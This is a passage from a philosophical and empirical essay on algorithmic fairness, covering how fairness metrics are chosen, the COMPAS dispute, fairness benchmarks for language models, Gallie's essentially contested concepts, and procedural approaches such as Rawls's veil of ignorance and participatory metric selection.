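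Equal error rates wouldn't solve the problem, because one group's errors could be worse than the other's. The service might make bad recommendations equally often to men and women, but men might have a 10% chance of liking theirs and women a 40% chance. The average loss per bad recommendation would then be 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

In the second case, a judge uses a "high risk" or "low risk" label to decide on parole. The only harm Loi and Heitz count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. They argue that neither sex is worse off if the judge does this to the same share of such people among men and women. When base rates differ, the labels can't also be calibrated, but nobody has grounds to complain about that. Unlike Bob in the film case, who has to act on what his score means, the prisoners are only affected by the judge's decision.

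The film case is convincing, but the parole case depends on whom one averages over. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, of whom 500 in A and 800 in B would not reoffend. If a judge wrongly holds 20% of those people in each group, the harm falls on 100 members of A and 160 of B. That is 10% of A and 16% of B, so B is worse off as a group. Loi and Heitz avoid this result by counting only people who would not reoffend. That choice is sensible, since nobody else can be wrongly held, but it is a further moral judgement and doesn't follow from the setting.

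Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a general rule for choosing the metric. Anyone using it has to specify the benefit or harm at stake (*U*), whatever justifies giving one person more of it than another (*J*), and the socially important groups (*G*). A decision procedure is fair only if people with the same *J* can expect the same *U* in every group:

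E(*U* | *G* = *g*, *J* = *j*) = E(*U* | *G* = *g′*, *J* = *j*), for all groups *g* and *g′* and every value *j*.

The metric depends on what counts as the benefit and what justifies receiving it. If the benefit is the decision and the true outcome justifies it, people with the same outcome must have the same chance of a favourable decision in each group, which means equal error rates. If the benefit is the outcome and the decision justifies it, people who received the same decision must have the same chance of a good outcome in each group, which is a form of calibration for yes-or-no decisions.

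Their example of the first kind is a city that pays cash to keep children in school. The benefit is the cash, and it is justified because the child would otherwise leave early, so the city should equalise error rates. For the second kind, they imagine a company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car and advises the riskier drivers not to race. They suppose that drivers the company clears deserve to survive and that drivers who ignore a warning have no such claim. The company should then make sure that the drivers it clears face the same risk of death in every group.

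Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this moral theory to fit the metric. It is hard to believe that an overconfident driver has no claim to survive. They also say that in many settings the rule may support neither metric. The rule therefore gives calibration little support in practice, though this isn't a fault in the rule.

The rule does offer an answer to Hedden's coin case, in which error rates differed between two rooms and nobody had a complaint, because rooms, unlike races, are not socially important groups. If a teacher misjudges young students more often, and one religious group happens to be younger, Loi and colleagues would call the marking unfair to that group even though religion plays no part in it. They rely mainly on intuition for the claim that such groups matter in themselves. They think most people would object if courts convicted 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of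 innocent white men, even if something other than race explained the gap.

By the stakes argument, the charity's offer of debt advice was fair, because it missed 40% of the people in need in each group. By the rule of Loi and colleagues it was unfair, because people who don't need the advice must also have equal chances of getting it, and 20% of them got it in A but only 5% in B. How much this difference matters depends on what the charity offers. People in B could reasonably resent it if the charity were handing out cash, but they would probably not care if it were debt advice.

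### How the data came about

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, instead base the choice of metric on the data. They take fairness to be counterfactual fairness, which Castro also favours. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different. But Anthis and Veitch prove that, under certain assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to one of the familiar metrics, and that the right metric depends on what went wrong in collecting the data.

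A counterfactually fair predictor can use only traits that group membership does not affect. What happens next depends on how those traits relate to the group in the records:

- **Measurement error.** Suppose race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. The traits that race doesn't affect are then spread alike in every group, so a predictor that uses only those traits selects each group at the same rate. Fairness here means demographic parity.
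- **Selection on the outcome.** A hospital's records might include richer patients who had routine tests, but poorer patients only when they were seriously ill. Poorer patients in the records then have the disease more often. Once one compares sick patients with sick patients, and healthy with healthy, the traits are alike again, so fairness means equal error rates.
- **Selection on the predictors.** A bank has records only for people who chose to borrow from it, and both their finances and their group influenced that choice. The groups in the records then differ in their finances, but two people with the same finances are equally likely to repay. Fairness means calibration.

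Anthis and Veitch checked this on a standard dataset of adults' incomes. They invented a protected group, damaged the data in each of the three ways, and trained a counterfactually fair predictor on each version. In each case the gap between groups almost vanished on the metric they expected, and only on that one (signs omitted):

| Fault in the data | Demographic parity gap | Error rate gap | Calibration gap |
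|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

The fair predictor also did well on undamaged data. With measurement error, it was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a predictor that used group membership freely. With selection on the outcome, the figures were 86.6% and 85.7%, and with selection on the predictors, both scored 87.0%. So a predictor can lose accuracy on biased records without becoming less accurate about the world.

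The proofs rest on the strong assumption that group membership and the true outcome do not affect each other. In Anthis and Veitch's COMPAS illustration, race influences arrests but not crime. If discrimination makes people poorer, and poverty leads some of them to steal, the assumption fails. Real records can also have several of these faults at once, and then perhaps none of the metrics matches. Counterfactual fairness is also unclear. Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a Black defendant, and ask what it would mean for him to have been white. He might have been born to white parents in the same mostly Black neighbourhood, or grown up somewhere else with different schools. They don't claim to know which comparison is right.

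Their method also does not depend on what anyone does with a prediction. If the bank and the charity use the same default records, both should use the same metric, whereas under the stakes argument they should use different ones. Both methods start from "the setting", but the term has a different meaning in each.

These results also give pluralism only limited support, because Anthis and Veitch have a single definition of fairness with three ways to test for it, and Loi and colleagues apply one equation everywhere. Someone could accept all their results and still believe that fairness means the same thing in every setting, much as a doctor can use different tests for the same disease. Showing that the metric should vary is much easier than showing, as Walzer and Miller try to, that the underlying reasons vary too.

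### Agreeing on the setting but not the metric

People who agree about the setting may still disagree about the metric, so the setting may not determine the metric. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in a textbook on machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, distinguishes three views of equal opportunity that could lead to such disagreement. On the narrow view, a decision-maker should treat people alike if they are alike now. On the middle view, the decision-maker should discount some present differences because they result from injustice or bad luck. On the broad view, society should ensure that people with similar ability and ambition can achieve similar things.

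In Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring case, past discrimination meant that far fewer women than men were qualified. Someone with the narrow view could be satisfied with the committee's equal error rates, under which it approved 194 men and 66 women. Someone with the middle view might want it to approve 130 of each, which is demographic parity. Someone with the broad view might think the damage happened years earlier, in schools and training schemes, and that no rule for the committee could repair it. All three agree that the setting is hiring, that the good at stake is a job, and that it should go to people who deserve it.

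In insurance, similarly, a person's genes may be the best available guide to their future health. People who think discrimination is wrong because it uses irrelevant traits don't object to an insurer that sets prices by genes. Others do object, because they think discrimination is wrong when it uses traits people can't control, even though they accept the same facts about the same industry.

A pluralist can reply that these people have not described the setting fully. Hiring after decades of discrimination is a different setting from hiring without it, and perhaps calls for a different metric. This may be right, but if "the setting" includes everything that bears on the right choice of metric, then it determines the metric by definition, and people who disagree about the metric will disagree about the setting instead. Walzer accepted that members of a society can disagree about what a good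 means, and thought that a just society would then give them institutions in which to argue about it.

The view is most useful between these extremes. Knowing that a flag leads to jail, or that the police record one group's crimes more often, rules out some metrics that would look reasonable in the abstract, but it usually leaves more than one to choose from.

### Language models with no single setting

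A single large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, may sort job applications, edit emails and answer medical questions. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that no such model can be fair in general. A lender should ignore a person's sex, but a doctor may need that information, and so may a program that helps someone write about a dispute at work. Removing it to suit the lender would make the model worse for the other two uses. They also cite a 2021 theorem that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might be used on.

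Hiding protected traits from a model is hardly possible, because ordinary text is full of them. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, the reader can no longer infer that Alice went to Brazil and spoke the language. Two models that are each fair alone may also be unfair when combined.

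"Impossibility" is a strong word for this. Apart from the theorem they cite, the argument is not mathematical, and they allow that someone may find a new framework that avoids the problem. But they make a good case that a developer can't certify a model as fair once and for all. A bank could still test the model on its own loan decisions, and they recommend this kind of context-specific testing.

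A model could also be fair across settings if it could recognise which one it was in. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested part of this ability in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 by never distinguishing between groups. But the law sometimes allows groups to be treated differently. A synagogue may prefer a Reform Jew to a Presbyterian as its director, and the US military draft has applied to men only.

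Each of the eight tests has 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four tests concern facts, such as which religious groups could argue for asylum, and four concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction that the model gets right. Contextual awareness falls when the model draws distinctions where it shouldn't. Guessing would score one third on each.

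Wang and colleagues tested ten models on these benchmarks in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had scored between 0.95 and 1 on established fairness tests, but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness, even on questions of fact. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was.

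The tests of fact make a strong case against identical treatment as a general standard. The tests of value are harder to interpret because they treat disputed answers as correct. In one, the correct response is that employers should try harder to recruit Black Americans to well-paid occupations where they are underrepresented. An opponent of affirmative action could understand the setting perfectly and still get every such question wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose tests that match their own values.

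Later work casts doubt on the scores themselves. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models samples of the same questions in 22 formats, changing only details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. On the test about harmful stereotypes, GPT-5.5's difference awareness ranged from 0.14, far below chance, to 0.40. On facts about occupations, it stayed between 0.85 and 0.90. Format typically accounted for 90% of the variation in a model's difference-awareness score. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) similarly reports that models' answers stopped following stereotypes once the researchers added a little irrelevant context. A model may therefore pass a fairness test in one context and fail it in another that differs only in irrelevant details.

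In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models consider the setting and decide whether each case called for equal or different treatment before answering the question. On the four tests of value, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. They infer that the models already had the ability but defaulted to equal treatment because it was the easier rule.

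However, the models were poor at the first step. Half of the cases in each test call for different treatment, but GPT-5.6 Luna chose it in 97% of the cases about recruitment and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. Its choices seem to have depended more on the topic than on the case. The labels may explain some of this, since Zhang and colleagues named the options "Liberty" and "Difference", after two principles of the philosopher John Rawls. But when Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct choice, the models' final answers hardly improved in the two tests about stereotypes and offensive phrases.

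## The view that fairness is contested at its core

Pluralists hope that people who agree on the setting will also agree on what fairness requires in it. Some writers think people will still disagree, because arguing about what fairness requires is part of using the word, much as arguing about what counts as art is part of being a critic.

The idea comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, whose *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) contrasts two disagreements about a picture. People who disagree about whether it is in oils or tempera agree on what "painted in oils" means, and can test the paint. People who disagree about whether it is a work of art may notice that they use the term differently and still each argue that the other has the wrong idea of art. Gallie called concepts like art essentially contested. He claimed that no argument can settle disputes about them, but that the disputes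 are genuine because good arguments and evidence sustain them.

His model is an imaginary sport, something like skittles. Every team bowls, but one relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Nobody keeps score and there are no judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions. At any time one team has the most supporters, but that doesn't settle which team is champion, because the other fans still think their own team plays better.

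Gallie then imagines a wavering fan who sees a brilliant display of speed bowling and changes sides. Committed fans of the other teams don't switch, but they are impressed and want their own team to respond. So evidence can matter in a dispute even though it will never settle it. ProPublica's figures on COMPAS had this kind of effect. Even Hedden, who denies that fairness requires equal error rates, treats unequal ones as possible evidence of unfairness.

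### Whether fairness meets Gallie's conditions

Gallie listed seven conditions for a concept to be essentially contested. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, and he admitted that none of them fits the conditions perfectly. He didn't discuss fairness.

An essentially contested concept has to be one of praise, and what it praises has to have several parts. Fairness passes on both counts. To call a bail system fair is to commend it, and people may commend it for accurate scores, consistent judges, errors that don't fall mainly on one race, or the chance it gives defendants to answer. (A programmer who uses "fair" only as a name for equal error rates isn't praising anything, and can settle whether a system is "fair" by counting.)

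People must also be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. Someone can reasonably insist, for example, that accuracy matters more than evenly spread errors. Gallie thought that social justice, the closest of his examples to fairness, had only two rival descriptions. Under one, people should get what they have earned. Under the other, everyone who cooperates should get what they need for a worthwhile life. He found both in the Bible, in the parables of the talents and the vineyard. If he was right, fairness may be less contested than the dozens of metrics suggest, since many could be variations on a few ideas.

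The standard for success must be open to changes that nobody can predict. Fairness easily meets this condition, since nobody in 1956 could have said what would make a language model fair.

Each side must also know that others use the word differently and have some grasp of their reasons. ProPublica and Northpointe did, at least after they had replied to each other. This is less clear in other cases. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, some developers associated fairness with good data, some with a model that doesn't discriminate, and some with ethical responsibility for the whole product. People with such different ideas may never notice that they disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars of algorithmic fairness also often talk past one another because they haven't explained what they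 think fairness requires.

Gallie required that every side trace its idea back to a shared exemplar, an admired team or tradition of teams that they all accept as showing how to play. Each team has imitated the exemplar but has given its features different weights. He included this requirement to answer the objection that the teams may not be playing the same game. One may be trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they may think they are rivals only because they share the word "champions".

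Fairness has no obvious original exemplar. But for democracy, Gallie accepted a long and vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, so perhaps a few familiar cases are enough for fairness, such as siblings sharing a cake or a judge who treats friends and strangers alike. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could claim the impartial judge. Northpointe could say that such a judge reads the same evidence the same way whoever the defendant is, while ProPublica could say that the judge wouldn't keep jailing harmless people of one race more often than those of another. This shared example is probably enough to make the dispute one argument instead of two. But if an exemplar can be this loose, almost any two people who use the same word might share one.

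Finally, the competition must plausibly bring people closer to what they admired in the exemplar, as when speed bowlers improve because they have to win over fans of spin. The COMPAS dispute has done some good in this way, since outsiders checked ProPublica's data and found mistakes. It has also encouraged researchers to produce so many metrics that a company can often find one its product passes. Gallie accepted that rivalry can do too much harm or ruin the thing people are competing over, and he declined to say whether it had helped democracy.

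### Whether "treat like cases alike" has any content

*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, calls fairness essentially contested. It cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that fairness has a constant part, the maxim that one should treat like cases alike, and a varying part, the standard for deciding which cases are alike. The law professor Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that this maxim is empty.

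Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so the maxim that like cases should be treated alike gives no guidance without a rule about which likenesses count. Suppose judges must release everyone whose chance of reoffending is below 20%. A judge who follows this rule will treat two people with a 10% chance alike, but only because the rule covers each of them. The maxim is then unnecessary, because it adds only that people entitled to the same treatment are entitled to the same treatment. Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* quotes Westen as concluding that equality "should be banished from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm".

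This is why both sides of the COMPAS dispute could invoke the maxim. In the two-group example, whether the system treats like cases alike depends entirely on who counts as alike:

| People who count as alike | Group A | Group B | Treated alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those without the outcome | 20% flagged | 5% flagged | No |
| Those with the outcome | 60% flagged | 60% flagged | Yes |
| Those flagged | 75% have the outcome | 75% have the outcome | Yes |
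| Those not flagged | 33% have the outcome | 10% have the outcome | No |

If the program ignores group membership, it gives the same result to any two people with the same answers, so its designer could claim to have followed the maxim perfectly.

*The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991), a review of a later book by Westen, gives similar cases from politics. A police force sets a minimum height that excludes more women than men. Critics call this unequal, and the force replies that it applies the same minimum to everyone. Waldron agrees that the real argument in such cases is about the rule. Sometimes equality isn't the issue. If the police break up Black citizens' demonstrations but not white citizens', a ban on both would not satisfy the Black demonstrators, who want to exercise their right to demonstrate.

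But Waldron thinks Westen's argument is incomplete, because people still have to choose between rules, and they often do so by asking which one respects everyone as having equal worth. If a country gave graduates two votes each and applied the rule without exception, other citizens could still object that it failed to show them equal respect. This idea of equality does have content, though both sides of the COMPAS dispute could probably claim it too.

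Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, objects that Westen proved only that equality is not enough on its own. In his view, only the idea of equality shows us that differences in treatment matter. This seems right about COMPAS. No one could use the maxim to choose a metric, but it helps explain why people thought the unequal false positive rates needed a justification. Burton adds that Westen's method would make legal rules empty too, which suggests the method proves too much.

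A mistake makes a good test of whether equality adds anything. Suppose a clerk's error frees a defendant who should have stayed in jail, and a second defendant is in exactly the same position. If Westen is right, the first defendant's release gives the second no reason to go free. Peters, another law professor, agrees that the usual maxim is a tautology, but identifies a principle of equality that is not. Under this principle, the way one person is treated is itself a reason to treat another the same way. Anyone who thinks the second defendant has even a weak complaint already accepts something like this principle.

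### Fairness metrics as measurements

If people mean different things by fairness, anyone who reports a fairness metric has to explain what it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, develop this point using methods from the social sciences. Social scientists use the word "construct" for something they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, and have to infer from what they can. If they measured socioeconomic status by income alone, for example, they would misjudge an artist with a low income and a large inheritance. Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is also a construct and that a fairness metric is an attempt to measure it. The metric therefore needs validating, like any other measurement.

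Jacobs and Wallach describe a series of tests for measurements, some of which can be applied to fairness metrics. One is that a measurement should stay the same if the thing it measures hasn't changed. They mention a respected teacher whom a scoring program gave 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. GPT-5.5's difference-awareness scores, which moved with the format of the questions, have the same problem. Another test is that a measurement should cover everything that matters about the construct. Demographic parity fails this test, since a system can satisfy it while choosing all the wrong people in one group.

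Another test is whether a measurement agrees with established measurements of the same thing. Calibration and the ten other criteria gave opposite results in Hedden's coin case, but nobody has an established measure of fairness to check them against. Jacobs and Wallach would also ask what happens when people act on the measurement. In the two-group example, wrongly flagging more people in B would improve the measurement by equalising the false positive rates, but it would make the system worse.

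Some social scientists think people must agree on what a concept means before anyone can validate a measurement of it. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that whoever uses a metric state which understanding of fairness it is meant to capture. They believe most disputes over metrics, including the one between ProPublica and Northpointe, are really about what fairness means, and so about values. They add that arguing about values in mathematical terms shuts out many of the people the decisions affect.

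This is mostly persuasive, but disputes about values are harder to separate from disputes about measurement than Jacobs and Wallach suggest. Long and Lippert-Rasmussen both asked whether belonging to the other group would have made any difference to people, but they reached opposite conclusions about calibration. Their disagreement looks more like two attempts to measure one idea than a clash of values.

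The comparison with ordinary measurement also has a limit. Jacobs and Wallach describe a person's measured height as the true height plus an error:

*measured height* = *true height* + *error*

If the errors in measuring a person's height are random and average out to zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But there is no reason to expect the average of a system's gap in false positive rates and its gap in calibration to approach the system's true unfairness, and it isn't clear that such a value exists.

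### How engineers and the human sciences define fairness

In a March 2026 review, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 studies from the human sciences, including law, sociology and communication. They sorted the definitions in each field, and a work could count under more than one:

| Field | Definition of fairness | Works |
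|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Results that don't discriminate | 45 of 45 |
| Software engineering | An impartial, consistent and respectful process | 19 of 45 |
| Software engineering | A formal property of the system | 19 of 45 |
| Human sciences | A product of history, power and structural inequality | 23 of 25 |
| Human sciences | The result of law, governance and shared values | 6 of 25 |
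| Human sciences | An ethical principle | 3 of 25 |

Valença and de Souza Santos planned to ask which metrics each field used, but dropped the question for the human sciences because it didn't apply. Seven of the 25 studies argued that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, can't be made fair and that people should refuse to build them.

The contrast is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. One criterion for choosing studies from the human sciences was that they criticise engineers' approaches to fairness, so their criticism is unsurprising. Engineers are also less confident than the table suggests, and often mention the importance of context and the lack of an agreed definition. Many still hope for a universal definition, which Gallie would not have expected them to find. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) describes such a definition as a major challenge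 that would bring great benefits if researchers could meet it.

The two fields may also be answering different questions. Valença and de Souza Santos give the example of Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro who died after navigation software sent them through militia-controlled areas. They say that no fairness metric captures what went wrong. That is true, but an engineer could agree and call the software dangerous rather than unfair. If so, perhaps the engineer and the sociologist disagree only about how broadly to use the word "fair".

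### Whether essentially contested concepts exist

In the dissertation *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the fullest study of Gallie's idea, the philosopher Joonas Pennanen (2021) concludes that attempts to prove that such concepts exist "have arguably failed". None of Gallie's seven conditions guarantees that a dispute will be endless, and no clear combination of them does either. So even if fairness meets all seven, someone might still settle what it means.

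Pennanen also thinks that Gallie failed to show that the disputes are genuine. A fan may have good reasons for changing sides, but neither those reasons nor the shared exemplar proves that both sides were arguing about the same thing. If two people's ideas of fairness differ completely, it is hard to see what concept they share, but if they share a core, that core isn't contested.

He proposes looking at what people do with a concept instead of searching for a special structure inside it. People who argue about marriage may start with different concepts, but they face a common problem, roughly how to arrange unions between partners, and each side tries to persuade the others to adopt its concept as the best solution. On this account, we can tell which concepts are essentially contested only by looking at actual disputes. The COMPAS dispute fits this quite well. Even if ProPublica and Northpointe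 had different concepts of fairness, their dispute could be genuine because they faced the same problem of how courts should treat defendants from groups with different rearrest rates.

Long disagreement also doesn't show that a question has no answer. People disagreed for centuries about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. They have argued about fairness for much longer, but the dispute over fairness metrics is only about ten years old, far too recent to call endless.

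Some of the disagreement about fairness may be verbal. One test is to ban the word "fair" and see whether anything is left to argue about. ProPublica and Northpointe could accept all of each other's figures and still disagree about whether courts should use the COMPAS score, so their dispute wasn't only about a word. But part of what remains is factual. If it turned out that police were just as likely to catch white offenders as Black ones, some critics of COMPAS would have less to object to. Anyone who calls a dispute about fairness essentially contested should first find out how much of it better evidence would settle.

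### What persistent disagreement implies

What is left after that depends partly on what moral claims are, a question that belongs to metaethics.

Moral realists believe that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, if one person says fairness requires calibration and another denies it, and they mean the same thing by "fairness", at least one of them is mistaken. Realists can explain the disagreement by self-interest, ignorance or the difficulty of the subject. Their opponents answer that such disagreements often persist even when none of these explanations seems to apply. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that differences in how people live explain the variation in moral codes better than the idea that most people see the moral facts badly. Realists can reply that philosophers also keep disagreeing about realism, yet few of them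 conclude that there is no fact about whether it is true. But even a realist should probably be less confident in a definition that careful people with the same evidence reject.

Relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to some standard, such as that of a society. Two people who disagree about what is fair could then both be right by their own standards. This explains why the disagreement persists, but it almost implies that they don't disagree at all, just as we don't disagree if I say that it is raining in London and you say that it is dry in Paris. Knowing that each standard is correct for the people who hold it also doesn't help much when a judge in Broward County has to decide whether to release a defendant whose neighbours hold several different standards.

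Expressivists think that calling a decision unfair mainly expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. Charles Stevenson, an early defender of this view, pointed out that people can disagree in attitude even when they agree on every fact. A couple who want to eat out together may know all about two restaurants and still be in real conflict because each prefers a different one. This view fits the part of the COMPAS dispute that remained once everybody had the same figures. It fits less well with the way people argue about fairness, since they offer reasons and worry that they might be wrong. Modern expressivists have put much of their effort into explaining why it makes sense to do so.

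Gallie's position lies somewhere between these views. He conceded to the "attitude-moralists" of his day that arguments can't fully explain why one style of play appeals to some fans and another style to others. But he thought the wavering fan had recognised something of value in the game, not merely changed mood. A realist could accept this and add that one team really is the best, even if nobody can prove it. Pennanen likewise says his account is not anti-realist. So one can think people will always argue about fairness and still believe that some of them are right.

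Gallie also asked what would happen if everyone recognised that a concept was essentially contested. He hoped that they would take their opponents more seriously and argue better. But he saw that some might lose hope of persuading anyone and decide "to cut the cackle, to damn the heretics". With algorithms, the more likely danger is that a company will say that, since nobody can define fairness, its own metric is as good as any other. That doesn't follow. The fans in Gallie's example can't prove that their team is the best, but they still have to watch the other teams play and explain why they prefer their own.

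## The view that people can agree on a procedure instead

A court that uses risk scores can't wait until everyone agrees about fairness. Some writers therefore propose that people agree on how to choose a standard, even if they can't agree on which one is correct. Elections work roughly like this. Voters who disagree about policy mostly accept the winner because they accept the rules.

### Three kinds of procedure

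The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can lead to a fair result. *Procedural justice* (2014), an entry in a reference book on Rawls, gives his examples. When two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece, so that each gets at least half by their own estimate. This is perfect procedural justice, because people know beforehand what a fair result would be and the procedure guarantees it. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice, because the right result is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no set of rules always achieves that. In pure procedural justice, such as a fair bet or a lottery, there is no right result to aim at, so any result is fair if everyone followed the rules.

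Automated bail decisions look most like trials, because the procedure can be followed correctly and still give the wrong result. If the right result is to release everyone who would not reoffend, no program can identify all of those people. Brisha Borden, whom COMPAS labelled high risk, would probably not be satisfied to hear that the software had worked as designed. Morss argues against Rawls that pure procedural justice best describes what we want even from criminal courts. That is hard to accept, because an innocent person convicted after a proper trial still seems to have grounds for complaint.

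But if automated decisions are like trials, a good procedure can't replace a definition. An imperfect procedure aims at a result that people can describe in advance, and people disagree about what that result should be for algorithms. A proceduralist can reply by using a pure procedure to choose the standard. A county could hold a fair vote between equal error rates and predictive parity, and the winner would be the fair standard for that county. Each bail decision would then be an imperfect attempt to meet it.

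### Agreeing on principles or agreeing on cases

Rawls used a pure procedure to choose principles of justice for a whole society. He imagined people agreeing on one conception of justice from a list of rivals, in what he called the original position, behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own race, sex, talents, wealth or values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. Since nobody can favour themselves, Rawls held that whatever they agree on is fair. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and an economy that makes the worst-off as well off as possible.

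Rawls meant this for a society's main institutions, but it can also be applied to the two-group example. Suppose a flag means jail, and people don't know whether they will be in group A or group B. Equalising the false positive rates by wrongly flagging another 120 people in B would raise everyone's chance of being jailed needlessly from 7% to 13% and help nobody, so they would reject it.

Other choices are harder. Suppose another system wrongly flags 75 people in each group, instead of 100 in A and 40 in B:

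| | Original system | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate in A | 20% | 15% |
| False positive rate in B | 5% | 9.4% |
| Chance of being wrongly flagged, behind the veil | 7% | 7.5% |

Someone who wants the lowest overall risk would keep the original system, while someone who worries most about being in the worst position would switch. The economist John Harsanyi used a thought experiment much like Rawls's but disagreed with him about what people would choose, concluding that they would maximise average welfare.

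Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, points out that people who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular case, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, some people want to protect an endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, and others because it might yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without deciding who is right. Rawls hoped for the reverse, that people could agree on abstract principles despite disagreeing about particulars.

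People can also agree on a principle and disagree about cases, as when they favour racial equality but are divided on affirmative action. They agree on "treat like cases alike" in this way, which is why it did so little to settle the COMPAS dispute. Sunstein is more interested in agreements about who should win a case, supported by a narrow reason. Such agreements suit judges, who have many cases and little time, and who have to go on working together. Leaving one another's deepest beliefs alone is also a way for them to show respect.

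People with different theories of fairness could probably agree that Vernon Prater, who had served time for armed robbery, should not have scored lower than Borden. But a programmer can't work out how to score thousands of other defendants from agreement about two. Sunstein would answer that people can also agree on rules without sharing a theory, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. A maximum gap between groups could be such a rule.

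He quotes Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission relied on history instead of working out how much punishment each crime deserved. "We couldn't", Breyer explained, because there were good arguments in opposite directions. This was practical, but it would be risky for algorithms, because many critics of risk scores think past practice was itself unfair.

### People choosing metrics together

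*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people with no background in AI could agree on a fairness metric. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. The 18 participants were shown a program that rated people in a public German dataset as good or bad credit risks.

Each participant first spent an hour alone with a researcher. They used software that described eight metrics in plain words and charts, and they could click through to the individual applicants behind each number. The researcher then asked for their three favourite metrics in order, the largest unfairness they would tolerate, and their reasons. Luo and colleagues then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences. Each team had an hour to review the metrics and negotiate a choice that every member could accept.

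Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, more than chose any other metric. It requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same kind of job. Six people chose counterfactual fairness, applied here to age, sex and status as a foreign worker. Five chose consistency, which requires similar applicants to get the same rating. Two people put counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. Nobody put demographic parity first, although researchers use it more than any other metric.

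All three teams reached agreement, and all did so by combining metrics:

| Team | How it decided | Main metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes, then discussion | Conditional statistical parity | Counterfactual fairness |
| 2 | Compromise after a failed vote | Conditional statistical parity | Counterfactual fairness and consistency |
| 3 | Debate, led by two members | Counterfactual fairness | Conditional statistical parity |

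Discussion did not always help. In Team 2, each member defended their favourites and nobody changed their mind. In Team 1, a three-three split led people to examine the metrics more closely, and they settled on using the second metric to review complaints.

This is encouraging, since 17 strangers (one person missed the team session) did in an hour what the experts have not managed in ten years. But their task was easier, because no loans depended on the result and the teams didn't have to say what a bank should do if improving its program on one metric made it worse on the other. Everyone was also a potential borrower, and a lender might have cared more about the share of approved applicants who repay.

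Cases where affected people chose the standard for a system in actual use are harder to find. The nearest that Luo and colleagues mention is WeBuildAI, a project that used voting to build an algorithm for distributing donated food. Its participants decided how to share out the food, not which fairness metric to apply. Luo and colleagues knew of no earlier study in which people negotiated over the metrics themselves.

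### Managing fairness continuously

In *MIS Quarterly* (2026), Arun Rai, Jing Tian and Ling Xue propose a procedure for organisations. They describe fairness, in a theory called FAIR, as a set of conflicts that an organisation has to keep managing and will never finally resolve. In an interview with Livingston (2026) in *Q&A*, Tian compares fairness to cybersecurity, which no company can handle with a single inspection.

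Her example is a program that decides which emergency patients to treat first. A doctor may want the same criteria for everyone, a patients' advocate may want priority for underserved communities, and an administrator may want to treat as many people as possible. Under FAIR, AI agents monitor the program and flag disparities, and people decide which disparities matter. The agents then propose and test changes to the data, the model or the rules that turn predictions into decisions. People weigh the trade-offs and approve the changes. A central team sets minimum requirements, which local teams adapt, and higher-stakes decisions get more human oversight.

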